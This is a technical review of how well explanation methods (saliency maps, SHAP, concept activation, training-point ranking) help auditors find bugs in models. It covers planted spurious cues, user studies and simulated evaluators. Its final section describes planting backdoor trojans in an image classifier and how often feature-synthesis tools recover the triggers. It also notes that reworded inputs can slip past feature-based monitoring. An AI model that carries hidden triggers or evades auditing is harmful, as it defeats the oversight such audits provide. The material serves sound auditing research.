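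To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input and choose any attribution. They then raise or lower the model's output outside that range until its average over the baseline produces the chosen attribution. Doing this for both behaviours gives two models that have the same attribution but differ in the behaviour the user cares about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem non-identifiability and argues that a method should show all the explanations that fit instead of reporting an arbitrary one.

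An auditor might suspect that a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark in X-rays. An attribution score of zero on the watermark doesn't establish that the classifier ignores it. Getting the same result from SHAP and integrated gradients adds little reassurance, because both methods share the usual attribution axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that these axioms lead methods towards similar attributions.

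Plain gradients aren't complete, but they measure how the output responds to a small enough change. They can fail for larger changes. For example, extrapolating from the slope of g at 1 predicts an output of about −1.64 at an input of 1.5, but the true output is 1.5.

#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then test for it by running the model repeatedly. For example, they can change a feature to see whether the output depends on it.

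They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and somewhere inside an interval of length δ it changes by ε. It must then differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L, so a random query lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The probability that n queries all miss it is

(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find the change about 92% of the time. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output. However, the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

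An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can paste it onto other images or erase it, which takes far fewer queries than varying each pixel separately. Like concept activation vectors, this test helps to confirm only faults that the auditor already suspects.

### Different methods, different neighbourhoods

In the example with f and g, the attribution of 1 correctly describes one change: moving the feature from 1 to the baseline of 0 lowers both outputs by 1. The slopes correctly describe another, a tiny nudge. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods differ in much the same way. Each one replaces the complicated model f with a simple linear model h that imitates it on altered versions of the input:

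h* = the h that minimises E[ℓ(f, h, x₀, ξ)]

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random alteration and ℓ measures how much the two models disagree. The range of alterations is the method's neighbourhood.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny random shifts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random shifts of a chosen size | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random shifts of a chosen size | Outputs |
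| Gradient × input | The whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Single features switched on or off | Outputs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with different weightings | Outputs |

Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme, so the results below don't apply to them.

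Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error, over all inputs, that a linear model can achieve. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. The explanation is a linear model, so its error must be at least d on some input, and a neighbourhood containing that input is enough to prove the theorem.

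If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Even when d is large, the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody will ever use. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that no method is best until the user says which changes matter.

An auditor can use this to choose a tool. They could use SmoothGrad, with shifts about as large as the differences they care about, to learn how a medical model responds to small differences in blood pressure. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP remove parts of the input, so they would be better for learning whether a classifier depends on a watermark.

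Han and colleagues also check whether a method recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. On continuous data, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and the methods that switch features off for binary data. They found none of the eight suitable for features with several discrete values. Their rule is less helpful for the watermark, because pixels are continuous but the watermark is either present or absent. In such cases, the type of change should matter more than the type of data.

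They also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 measurements. For each method, they altered the features it ranked as least important, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark can therefore favour a method by using the same kind of alteration as the method does, so auditors should check that the benchmark's alterations resemble the changes they care about.

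### How often do the failures happen?

A proof that a failure is possible doesn't show how often trained networks fail. This limitation matters little for the rank-one result, which describes what happens in any deep enough network that meets the conditions. Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in trained classifiers, where random starting vectors usually ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under the affected methods. The limitation matters much more for Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because its proof needs only two awkward models that training might never produce.

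Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer it by looking at averages. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they showed that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each network, they took 20 test inputs and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

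So these failures are common in ordinary networks, at least for questions about small changes to one feature. The image results are less relevant to most audits because each feature was a single pixel. An auditor usually looks for a bright region, and a map could be wrong about most individual pixels and still highlight a watermark.

#### What would make an explanation reliable?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied what background knowledge a user needs for an explanation to be informative. They start with every model the user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it then rules out some pattern of predictions on other data points. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient is uninformative, because the slope can change right next to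 the input. Even a model that stays very close to a straight line can have any slope at a given point. If the user also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope can change, the gradient becomes informative.

This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis, in which gradients succeeded, because that analysis concerned tiny changes to the input itself, not predictions for other data points. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit. Explaining more data points doesn't help in the unlimited cases.

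Günther and colleagues set a strict standard, because they credit an explanation only with what it rules out with certainty, and training may make the troublesome models very unlikely. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging, where an occasional wrong lead does little damage. Their positive results can also be weak in practice. The proof for trees of depth K uses about 2ᴷ sample points, or about a billion at depth 30. Still, their work suggests that before relying on the gradient, an auditor can check whether it stays steady around the input.

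#### Failures when a model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that when some features are strongly correlated, no method can rank features by overall importance in a way that is faithful to each model, stable across models and free of ties. Two equally good models can rely on different correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, so a faithful ranking that must order every feature has to change between them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

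This matters to an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the data or training process from one model. It matters much less to someone diagnosing a particular deployed model. If retraining makes a model rely on debt instead of income, a good diagnostic tool should report the difference.

#### Bounds for a particular model

Another response to the worst-case objection is to calculate limits for one trained network instead of a whole class of possible ones. Ladner and Althoff did this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which imitate part of a layer's computation using features people can label. They built a set of activations covering many rewordings of a sentence, then used verification software to calculate an upper bound on how far the autoencoder's or transcoder's output could be from the model's own. They also searched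 the set for large errors, which gives a lower bound on the worst error. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the software's pessimism alone doesn't explain the increase.

Small rewordings also changed which features were most active. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a rewording, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Swapping one word for a synonym reduced this overlap, averaged across layers, to 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoders and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's. An auditor who reads the features to spot dangerous requests could therefore miss one because of its wording. Some of the change comes from the language model itself, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of these swaps.

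Retraining one of the GPT-2 autoencoders with the verification method cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that a rewording wouldn't push them out of the top 20. Their calculations also treat each layer separately, because the software can't yet follow a set of rewordings through a whole language model.

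## Which bugs in an image classifier do explanations reveal?

Proofs and randomisation checks can identify some tools that are bound to fail, but a tool that passes them may still miss the fault an auditor cares about. To look for such gaps, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) planted four bugs in image classifiers and compared the maps that more than a dozen feature attribution methods produced for each bug. They also asked 54 people to judge faulty models using the maps. Later work has confirmed some of their results and narrowed the scope of others.

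### The four bugs

Each of the team's three categories covers more than one defect. Training data can contain misleading cues or wrong labels. A model's parameters can go wrong if a coding error resets some layers to random numbers or keeps a layer fixed during training. At test time, the model may receive images unlike those it was trained on, or images prepared differently from the training images. The experiments covered four of these six defects: misleading cues, wrong labels, reset layers and unfamiliar images.

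#### A misleading background

For the data bugs, the researchers trained a small network on 8,600 photos to tell birds from dogs. When trained without any bug, it classified 94% of test photos correctly. The researchers planted a spurious signal by putting every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, they tested it on backgrounds with no animal. It labeled sky "bird" and bamboo "dog" 97% of the time.

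They compared each map with two reference masks. The strict mask puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed mask also weights each part of the background by the score the same method gives it when the animal is absent, since a method needn't treat every patch of sky as equally important. Against the relaxed mask, the SSIM ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 methods, whereas random noise scored almost zero. All the methods therefore gave the background similar scores whether or not an animal was there.

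Scores varied more on the strict mask. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, which had the two highest scores on the relaxed mask, scored below 0.08. The relaxed mask comes partly from the method's own output, so a method can score well on it by being consistent, even if it highlights only a small part of the background.

Later work supports the main result for large, visible cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) combines saliency maps from many images into a table of named parts, such as a Chihuahua's eyes. The tables exposed reliance on backgrounds and watermarks, even in cases where accuracy on unfamiliar data hardly changed. But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) reports shortcuts based on small patches that conventional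 attribution methods failed to expose. Bacha and George found them by tracing a prediction to specific regions of training images. Success at exposing reliance on a whole background is therefore weak evidence that a saliency map will reveal a smaller cue.

#### Wrong labels

Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training set. For each mislabelled photo, they compared the map from the network trained on this set with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps looked much the same whether the label was right or wrong.

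The design of the maps explains part of this. Their gradient maps show absolute values, and in a two-class network anything that raises the score for "bird" lowers the score for "dog" by the same amount, so the maps for the two answers are identical and can't show which label the network has learned for a photo. *CASE* (2025) reports that in networks with many classes, too, popular saliency methods often give similar maps for unrelated classes on the same image.

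The test may also have been too hard. The network's training accuracy was about 93%. If the researchers measured this against the flipped labels, as is usual, the network could still have been predicting the true class for up to two-thirds of the mislabelled photos. The maps for those photos would probably have changed little.

Tools that examine the training data work better for detecting mislabelled training images. In a small pilot, the team used influence functions to rank training images by how much each one affected the model's error on that same image. For 50 mislabelled images, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set. Influence functions also worked on the background bug. For 50 test images with a misleading background, 91% of the most influential training images had one too. Concept activation vectors also gave promising results on this bug. The team cautioned that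 both tools needed much more testing.

#### Reset layers

To test for damaged parameters, the researchers repeated the 2018 weight check on VGG-16. Maps from Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP barely changed after the loss of the upper layers, as the rank-one proof predicts. The other methods' maps did change.

#### Unfamiliar images

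The last bug was a mismatch between a network's training data and the pictures it is given. To test it, the team used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They computed maps for these pictures on a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, then on networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. A map that reveals the mismatch should look different on the wrong network.

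For plain gradients, the SSIM between the right network's map and the wrong one's was 0.70 for the digit network and 0.57 for the ImageNet network. The rank correlation between the maps' pixels was within 0.003 of zero in both cases. The two maps looked similar overall, but their rankings of pixel importance were unrelated. This pattern was common, but Guided Backprop's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 on the digit network, and some LRP-type maps looked very different on the ImageNet network.

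The gap between appearance and ranking suggests that a computer could use the numbers behind a map to detect unfamiliar images that a person would miss by looking at it. *GAIA* (2023) detects them from irregularities in a network's internal gradients. Far fewer of these gradients are exactly zero when the image is unlike the training data. The gradients therefore carry information about unfamiliar inputs, and the 2020 result is best read as a limit on inspecting maps by eye.

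### Which results could have been foreseen?

The table is only a rough guide to which bugs explanations reveal, because the 2020 tests measured how similar the maps were. They didn't measure how often an auditor would find each bug or raise a false alarm.

| Bug | Do the maps reveal it? | Could the method's definition have predicted this? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Yes, for most methods | Partly. Methods that remove parts of the image should detect a large cue, but gradients and SHAP offer no such guarantee |
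| Wrong labels | Probably not | Largely. A map shows where the evidence is, and the place can stay the same when the label changes |
| Reset upper layers | No for Guided Backprop and its relatives; the other maps change, but without a reference the change may go unnoticed | Yes for the failures, which follow from the propagation rules |
| Unfamiliar images | Not reliably by eye | Partly. Most methods use one image and one network, and have no record of what normal inputs look like |

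The definitions predicted failures better than successes. A short argument can show that a map lacks some information, such as which of two labels a network has learned, but it took an experiment to show that a map contains the right information in a form people can recognise.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, questioned whether all four bugs were worth testing. A network with reset layers gives wrong answers, so its low accuracy reveals the fault without any explanation. Explanations are most useful when a model is right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary test scores look fine. By this standard, the background bug is the most relevant of the four, and the maps also revealed it best.

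They also pointed out that experimenters usually show people only images or texts that contain the misleading cue. To show why this matters, they trained a classifier on film reviews after removing all the negative ones that contained the word "movie". On test reviews containing "movie", its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word. An auditor who reads explanations for 20 random reviews has at most a 49% chance of seeing even one that contains it, and needs at least 69 reviews for a 90% chance. In the bird and dog experiment, by contrast, every photo contained the cue. Auditors can therefore often miss a bug even if the tool reveals it in every example that contains the cue.

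### How people used the maps

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some machine learning experience. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs, the model's guess at each breed, and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

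The models in this study classified ten dog breeds, and the bugs differed slightly from those in the map tests. For the label bug, the researchers randomised every training label instead of flipping 10%. For the background bug, they gave each breed its own scene, such as snow for Great Pyrenees. The other two bug conditions were a model with a random last layer and a sound model shown breeds it had never learned.

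| Model | Median rating with gradients | With SmoothGrad | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels and the one with a random last layer, but the reason they gave was mostly that the predictions were wrong. They did the same when a sound model misnamed unfamiliar breeds. They were less certain about the model that used backgrounds. Most said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people relied mainly on the predictions.

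That was a sensible strategy for three of the four bugs, since anyone who can recognise a beagle can see when the model mislabels one. But the researchers tested the background model on images with the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions would mostly have been right. Some of the maps seem to have helped here. With SmoothGrad, the average rating fell from 3.77 for the sound model to 1.98 for the background model. With integrated gradients, it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05, so participants with those maps were no better than chance at telling the two models apart. The study compared the three kinds of map with each other but had no condition without maps, so we can't tell how much any of them added. The researchers also noted that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about.

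#### Later user studies

A larger experiment included the missing comparison. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied a few images with the model's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers to new images without seeing any maps.

One model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. People who saw an irrelevant heat map, made without the model, scored 61%, so the Grad-CAM maps did not help just by making people pay more attention. Maps also helped people learn how a model distinguished two families of leaves.

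Maps did not help in the third task, which used a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. Supporting this, the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three datasets, this is still a hypothesis, but an auditor could use it to predict that maps should be most useful when a model relies on the wrong part of the image.

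A common automatic score, similar to the occlusion test that Binder and colleagues used, did not help predict these results. Some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful to people.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps helped most consistently with detecting bugs and biases. The review includes a 2022 experiment led by Adebayo that reproduced the earlier pattern. Maps helped people judge models with a spurious signal more realistically, but not models with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs. Müller also describes evidence that maps were more helpful for confirming that a model relied on an artefact than for showing that it did not. In interviews, some AI developers stopped looking for further bugs once a few maps had revealed an apparent problem.

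### Can a simulation replace the user study?

User studies are expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimEvals, a way to screen methods before running a user study. It replaces the human participant with a machine-learning model, which this section calls the stand-in.

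The researchers choose a question with a known answer, such as whether a model's training data contained a certain bug. They collect many examples of the information a participant would see, including the explanations, and label each with the right answer. They train the stand-in on some of the examples and test it on the rest. If it does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably lacks the information needed to answer the question.

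Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks, all with tables of numbers instead of images:

- **Predicting an output.** The stand-in sees a person's census data and an explanation, and predicts the model's answer.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** It predicts whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. Each example has its own model, trained on a saddle-shaped surface, so that the stand-in can't simply memorise one model's behaviour.
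- **Finding a data bug.** It decides whether someone had replaced missing ages in the training data with the average age of 38, for some of the people with high incomes.

They compared the results with people's accuracy, using an earlier study by Hase and Bansal for the first task and 80 new participants for each of the others. Anchors, one of the methods, gives a rule, and the model usually gives the same answer for any input that meets it. GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and these curves serve as the explanation.

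| Task | Information | Stand-in | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Finding a data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

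The large differences between methods that appeared with the stand-in also appeared with people. LIME was best for predicting the effect of a change, while SHAP and GAM were best for finding the data bug. SHAP's poor result on changes also fits the theorem that complete and linear attributions can't guarantee doing better than guessing on such questions. The small differences didn't hold for people. SHAP gave the stand-in a slight advantage over no explanation, but people did slightly worse with SHAP than with no explanation.

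SimEvals also helps to interpret the 2020 user study. Chen and colleagues trained a stand-in for the participants to recognise dog-breed classifiers that had been trained on randomised labels. It was right more than 95% of the time when given the model's predictions, but only 50–65% of the time when given gradient or integrated-gradient maps. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This suggests that participants ignored the maps because the maps contained little useful information about that bug. The team couldn't recreate the background bug because the original code was unavailable, so the simulation hasn't been checked against the most encouraging of the 2020 results.

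#### Limits of the stand-in

The stand-in's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy. On the data-bug task, people were right about two-thirds of the time with explanations that allowed the stand-in to be right every time. Their accuracy with LIME varied widely because many participants learned to use it and others never did. In a pilot, a fuller definition of importance scores misled many people into thinking that a positive score meant that raising the feature would raise the output. A stand-in that learns only from examples can't make this mistake.

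The severity of the bug also matters. When the data bug affected 20% of the relevant records, the stand-in was always right with SHAP or GAM. When it affected 5%, the stand-in's accuracy fell to 81% with SHAP and 59% with GAM. An auditor would therefore need to run the simulation at the severity they expect.

A further difficulty is that accuracy combines two different numbers. Half the models in the data-bug task had the bug, so

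accuracy = ½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate)

An accuracy of 65% could mean a detection rate of 90% with a false alarm rate of 60%, or 50% with 20%. These two cases would have very different consequences in an audit, so researchers should report the two rates separately.

The method also needs many examples of the fault. For the data bug, each example was a separately trained model, and the team used up to 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. This takes little compute for small models of census data but a lot for large image or language models. The need for examples also means that SimEvals can only assess tools for faults that researchers already know how to plant.

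#### Language models as simulated users

More recent work asks a language model to play the user instead of training a stand-in. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how well they did depended on the model and on settings such as its memory of earlier questions. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations on a much larger scale than a human study would allow, and treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

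Such simulated users may be too good at the task. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to find badly worded questions before a real study. It cites earlier work in which language models reproduced classic experiments but gave unnaturally accurate answers. If the same happens with explanations, a simulation would overestimate people's detection rate.

The kind of explanation can also change the result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer a second question about a passage, with or without seeing an explanation of the model's first answer. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. The model's own step-by-step reasoning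 raised it by 18 to 24 points. One model's reasoning also helped predict another's answers, which suggests that much of this gain came from information about the passage rather than the model.

Hong and Roth then trained small student models to imitate the larger ones, with and without the explanations. The two approaches agreed about step-by-step reasoning, but their rankings of attributions correlated weakly or even negatively. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either approach matches human understanding. For now, a developer can use a simulation to discard explanations that contain little relevant information, but has to test people to measure a human auditor's detection rate. If the auditor is a language model, as in AuditBench, the developer can measure the rate directly by running that model on planted faults.

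## Can a tool find a fault that nobody suspected?

In the experiment with misleading backgrounds, the researchers knew which cue they had planted, and every photo they examined contained it. An auditor may not know what the cue is and may not have an image that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations still help in that situation (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

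One study examines whether explanation tools would show an engineer that her model is defective when she doesn't suspect the fault. In its example, she receives a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag, a text label on the images.

### Making models with a known dependence

The team used hand X-rays (sorted into five stages of bone development), knee X-rays (five grades of arthritis) and photos of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty hands. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the team classes the blur as non-visible.

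Training on such images doesn't guarantee that a model will use the cue, so the team measured its dependence with a spurious score. For a cue tied to class j:

spurious score = P(model predicts j after the cue is added | model did not predict j before)

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag switches 900 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These cut-offs leave out models that rely on a cue only some of the time, so the results describe how tools perform when the dependence is strong. A "normal" model could still rely on a cue that nobody tested.

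### What the three measures compare

An explanation depends on both the model, which may or may not rely on the cue, and the input, which may or may not contain it. The three measures compare different combinations of these conditions, and the false alarm measure has two versions.

| Measure | Explanation being tested | What it is compared with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the cue | A mask that marks only the cue | The tool finds the cue |
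| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, image without the cue | The tool gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, image with the cue | The normal model looks faulty |
| False alarm against the mask | Normal model, image with the cue | A mask that marks only the cue | The tool highlights a cue the model ignores |

The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an engineer has only untagged X-rays. If her maps look just like those from a normal model, she can't discover the fault from them.

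For saliency maps, the team measured similarity with SSIM, treating 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For concept activation and training-point ranking, they used a statistical test of whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution.

### Results for the tag, the stripes and the blur

The table gives the range of average scores across the three datasets.

| Method | Tag: known-signal detection | Tag: false alarm against the mask | Tag: cause for concern | Blur: known-signal detection |
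|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.42–0.76 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.13–0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.76–0.88 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.13–0.35 |

When the image contained the tag, maps from the spurious models usually matched the mask at least moderately well, but maps from the normal models did almost as well. For plain gradients on dog photos, the normal models scored higher (0.76) than the spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. Some of the similarity between maps and masks may come from the measure itself, because the mask for a small tag is mostly blank and so are many saliency maps.

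Guided Backprop had the best detection scores for the tag, but also high false alarm scores. This fits the earlier finding that its maps depend little on a network's upper layers, which would make maps from different models look alike.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution gives no warning when the cue is unknown. On their scale, the cause-for-concern scores clearly support this only for Guided Backprop. The other three methods scored 0.42 or less, so their maps of ordinary images differed a good deal between spurious and normal models. That difference wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no normal model to compare with and would see nothing in her maps that points to a tag. The cue may not be the cause of the difference, since retraining alone can change noisy gradient maps. Comparing two normal models would show how much of the difference comes from retraining, but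 the paper's tables don't include that comparison.

The methods did poorly on the blur even when the image contained it. The size of this failure is uncertain, because an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays.

Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the team tested both the planted cues and the regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. When they included the cue as a concept, the scores distinguished spurious models from normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. When they included only the hand regions, the scores did not distinguish the two kinds of model for any cue.

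Training-point ranking detected all three cues, as long as the test image contained the cue. In spurious models, more of the top-ranked training images then contained the cue too. But more of them also belonged to the test image's class, which some researchers treat as a sign of a good explanation. A user who checks only the classes could therefore become more confident in a faulty model.

### The blinded study

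Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. As in the 2020 user study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers randomly chose who would be told about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw explanations from one of three tools, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

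| Information | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible signals and used concept activation rejected the spurious model. Those who hadn't been told gave it a median rating of 3 with every tool, so they were undecided. The researchers conclude that no tool was effective for people who did not know about the signal.

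The tools did have some effect on these participants, who rated the spurious model lower than the 4 it got from people who saw only predictions. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, they also rated it lower than the normal model. With training-point ranking, they gave both models a 3, which suggests general caution rather than a diagnosis. A drop from 4 to 3 might lead an auditor to investigate further, but it would probably not stop a release.

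Telling people about possible signals also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, both for people using concept activation and for those who saw only predictions. A warning can therefore raise the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

### Why the gap was predictable

Each of these tools describes how a model responds to something the user supplies. A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. Concept activation tests only the concepts the user has chosen. If the X-ray is untagged, there is no particular reason for training-point ranking to put tagged training images first. An auditor could work this out from the tools' definitions, without training a model.

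The choice of output class matters too. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to explain the class tied to the cue, but the engineer doesn't know that class either.

Some methods try to work without a hypothesis. ACE, for example, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts. When the team checked whether the segmentation step would isolate their cues, it separated out the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

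An auditor who doesn't know the cue may still have images that contain it, and a larger random sample makes this more likely, as with the film reviews. The engineer may see the tag highlighted if her test images come from the hospital that supplied the training data. If they all come from another hospital, more images won't help. She also has to recognise that the highlighted feature is medically irrelevant, which is easy for a tag but much harder for a slight blur.

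### Rediscovering planted triggers

If no available image contains the cue, a tool can try to create one through feature synthesis. It starts with an arbitrary image or patch and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's score for a chosen class. If the model labels any image containing a fork as "cicada", a patch adjusted to raise the "cicada" score may come to look like a fork.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this approach with trojans. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a planted fault that makes a model give an unexpected output when a particular trigger is present. The researchers planted 12 in a ResNet-50 image classifier by fine-tuning it on altered data, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. There were four of each type:

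- **Patch trojans** respond to a small picture, such as a smiley face, pasted into the image. They worked on 92–98% of test images.
- **Style trojans** respond when the whole image takes on a texture, such as jaguar fur. They worked 82–100% of the time.
- **Natural-feature trojans** respond to an everyday object, such as a fork, that is already in the photo. The researchers planted these just by changing the labels of photos that contained the object. They worked 31–43% of the time.

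Half the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry made the model call a red wolf a goose.

#### Saliency with the trigger in view

The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage that an auditor wouldn't have with an unsuspected fault. They measured how well each map's scores correlated with the patch's location, and used a simple edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including plain gradients and LIME, did slightly better on average.

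Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on small features, large features and combinations of features. Pixel-by-pixel correlation is also a strict standard, because a noisy map can highlight the patch and still score poorly.

#### Feature synthesis without the trigger

They then tested seven existing feature-synthesis methods and two new ones, none of which received an image containing the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten synthesised images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the average success rate for each type of trojan.

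| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, an existing trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch, which optimises pixels directly | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Target visualisation, which draws the image with a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE (new), which searches for real photos that act like synthesised patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
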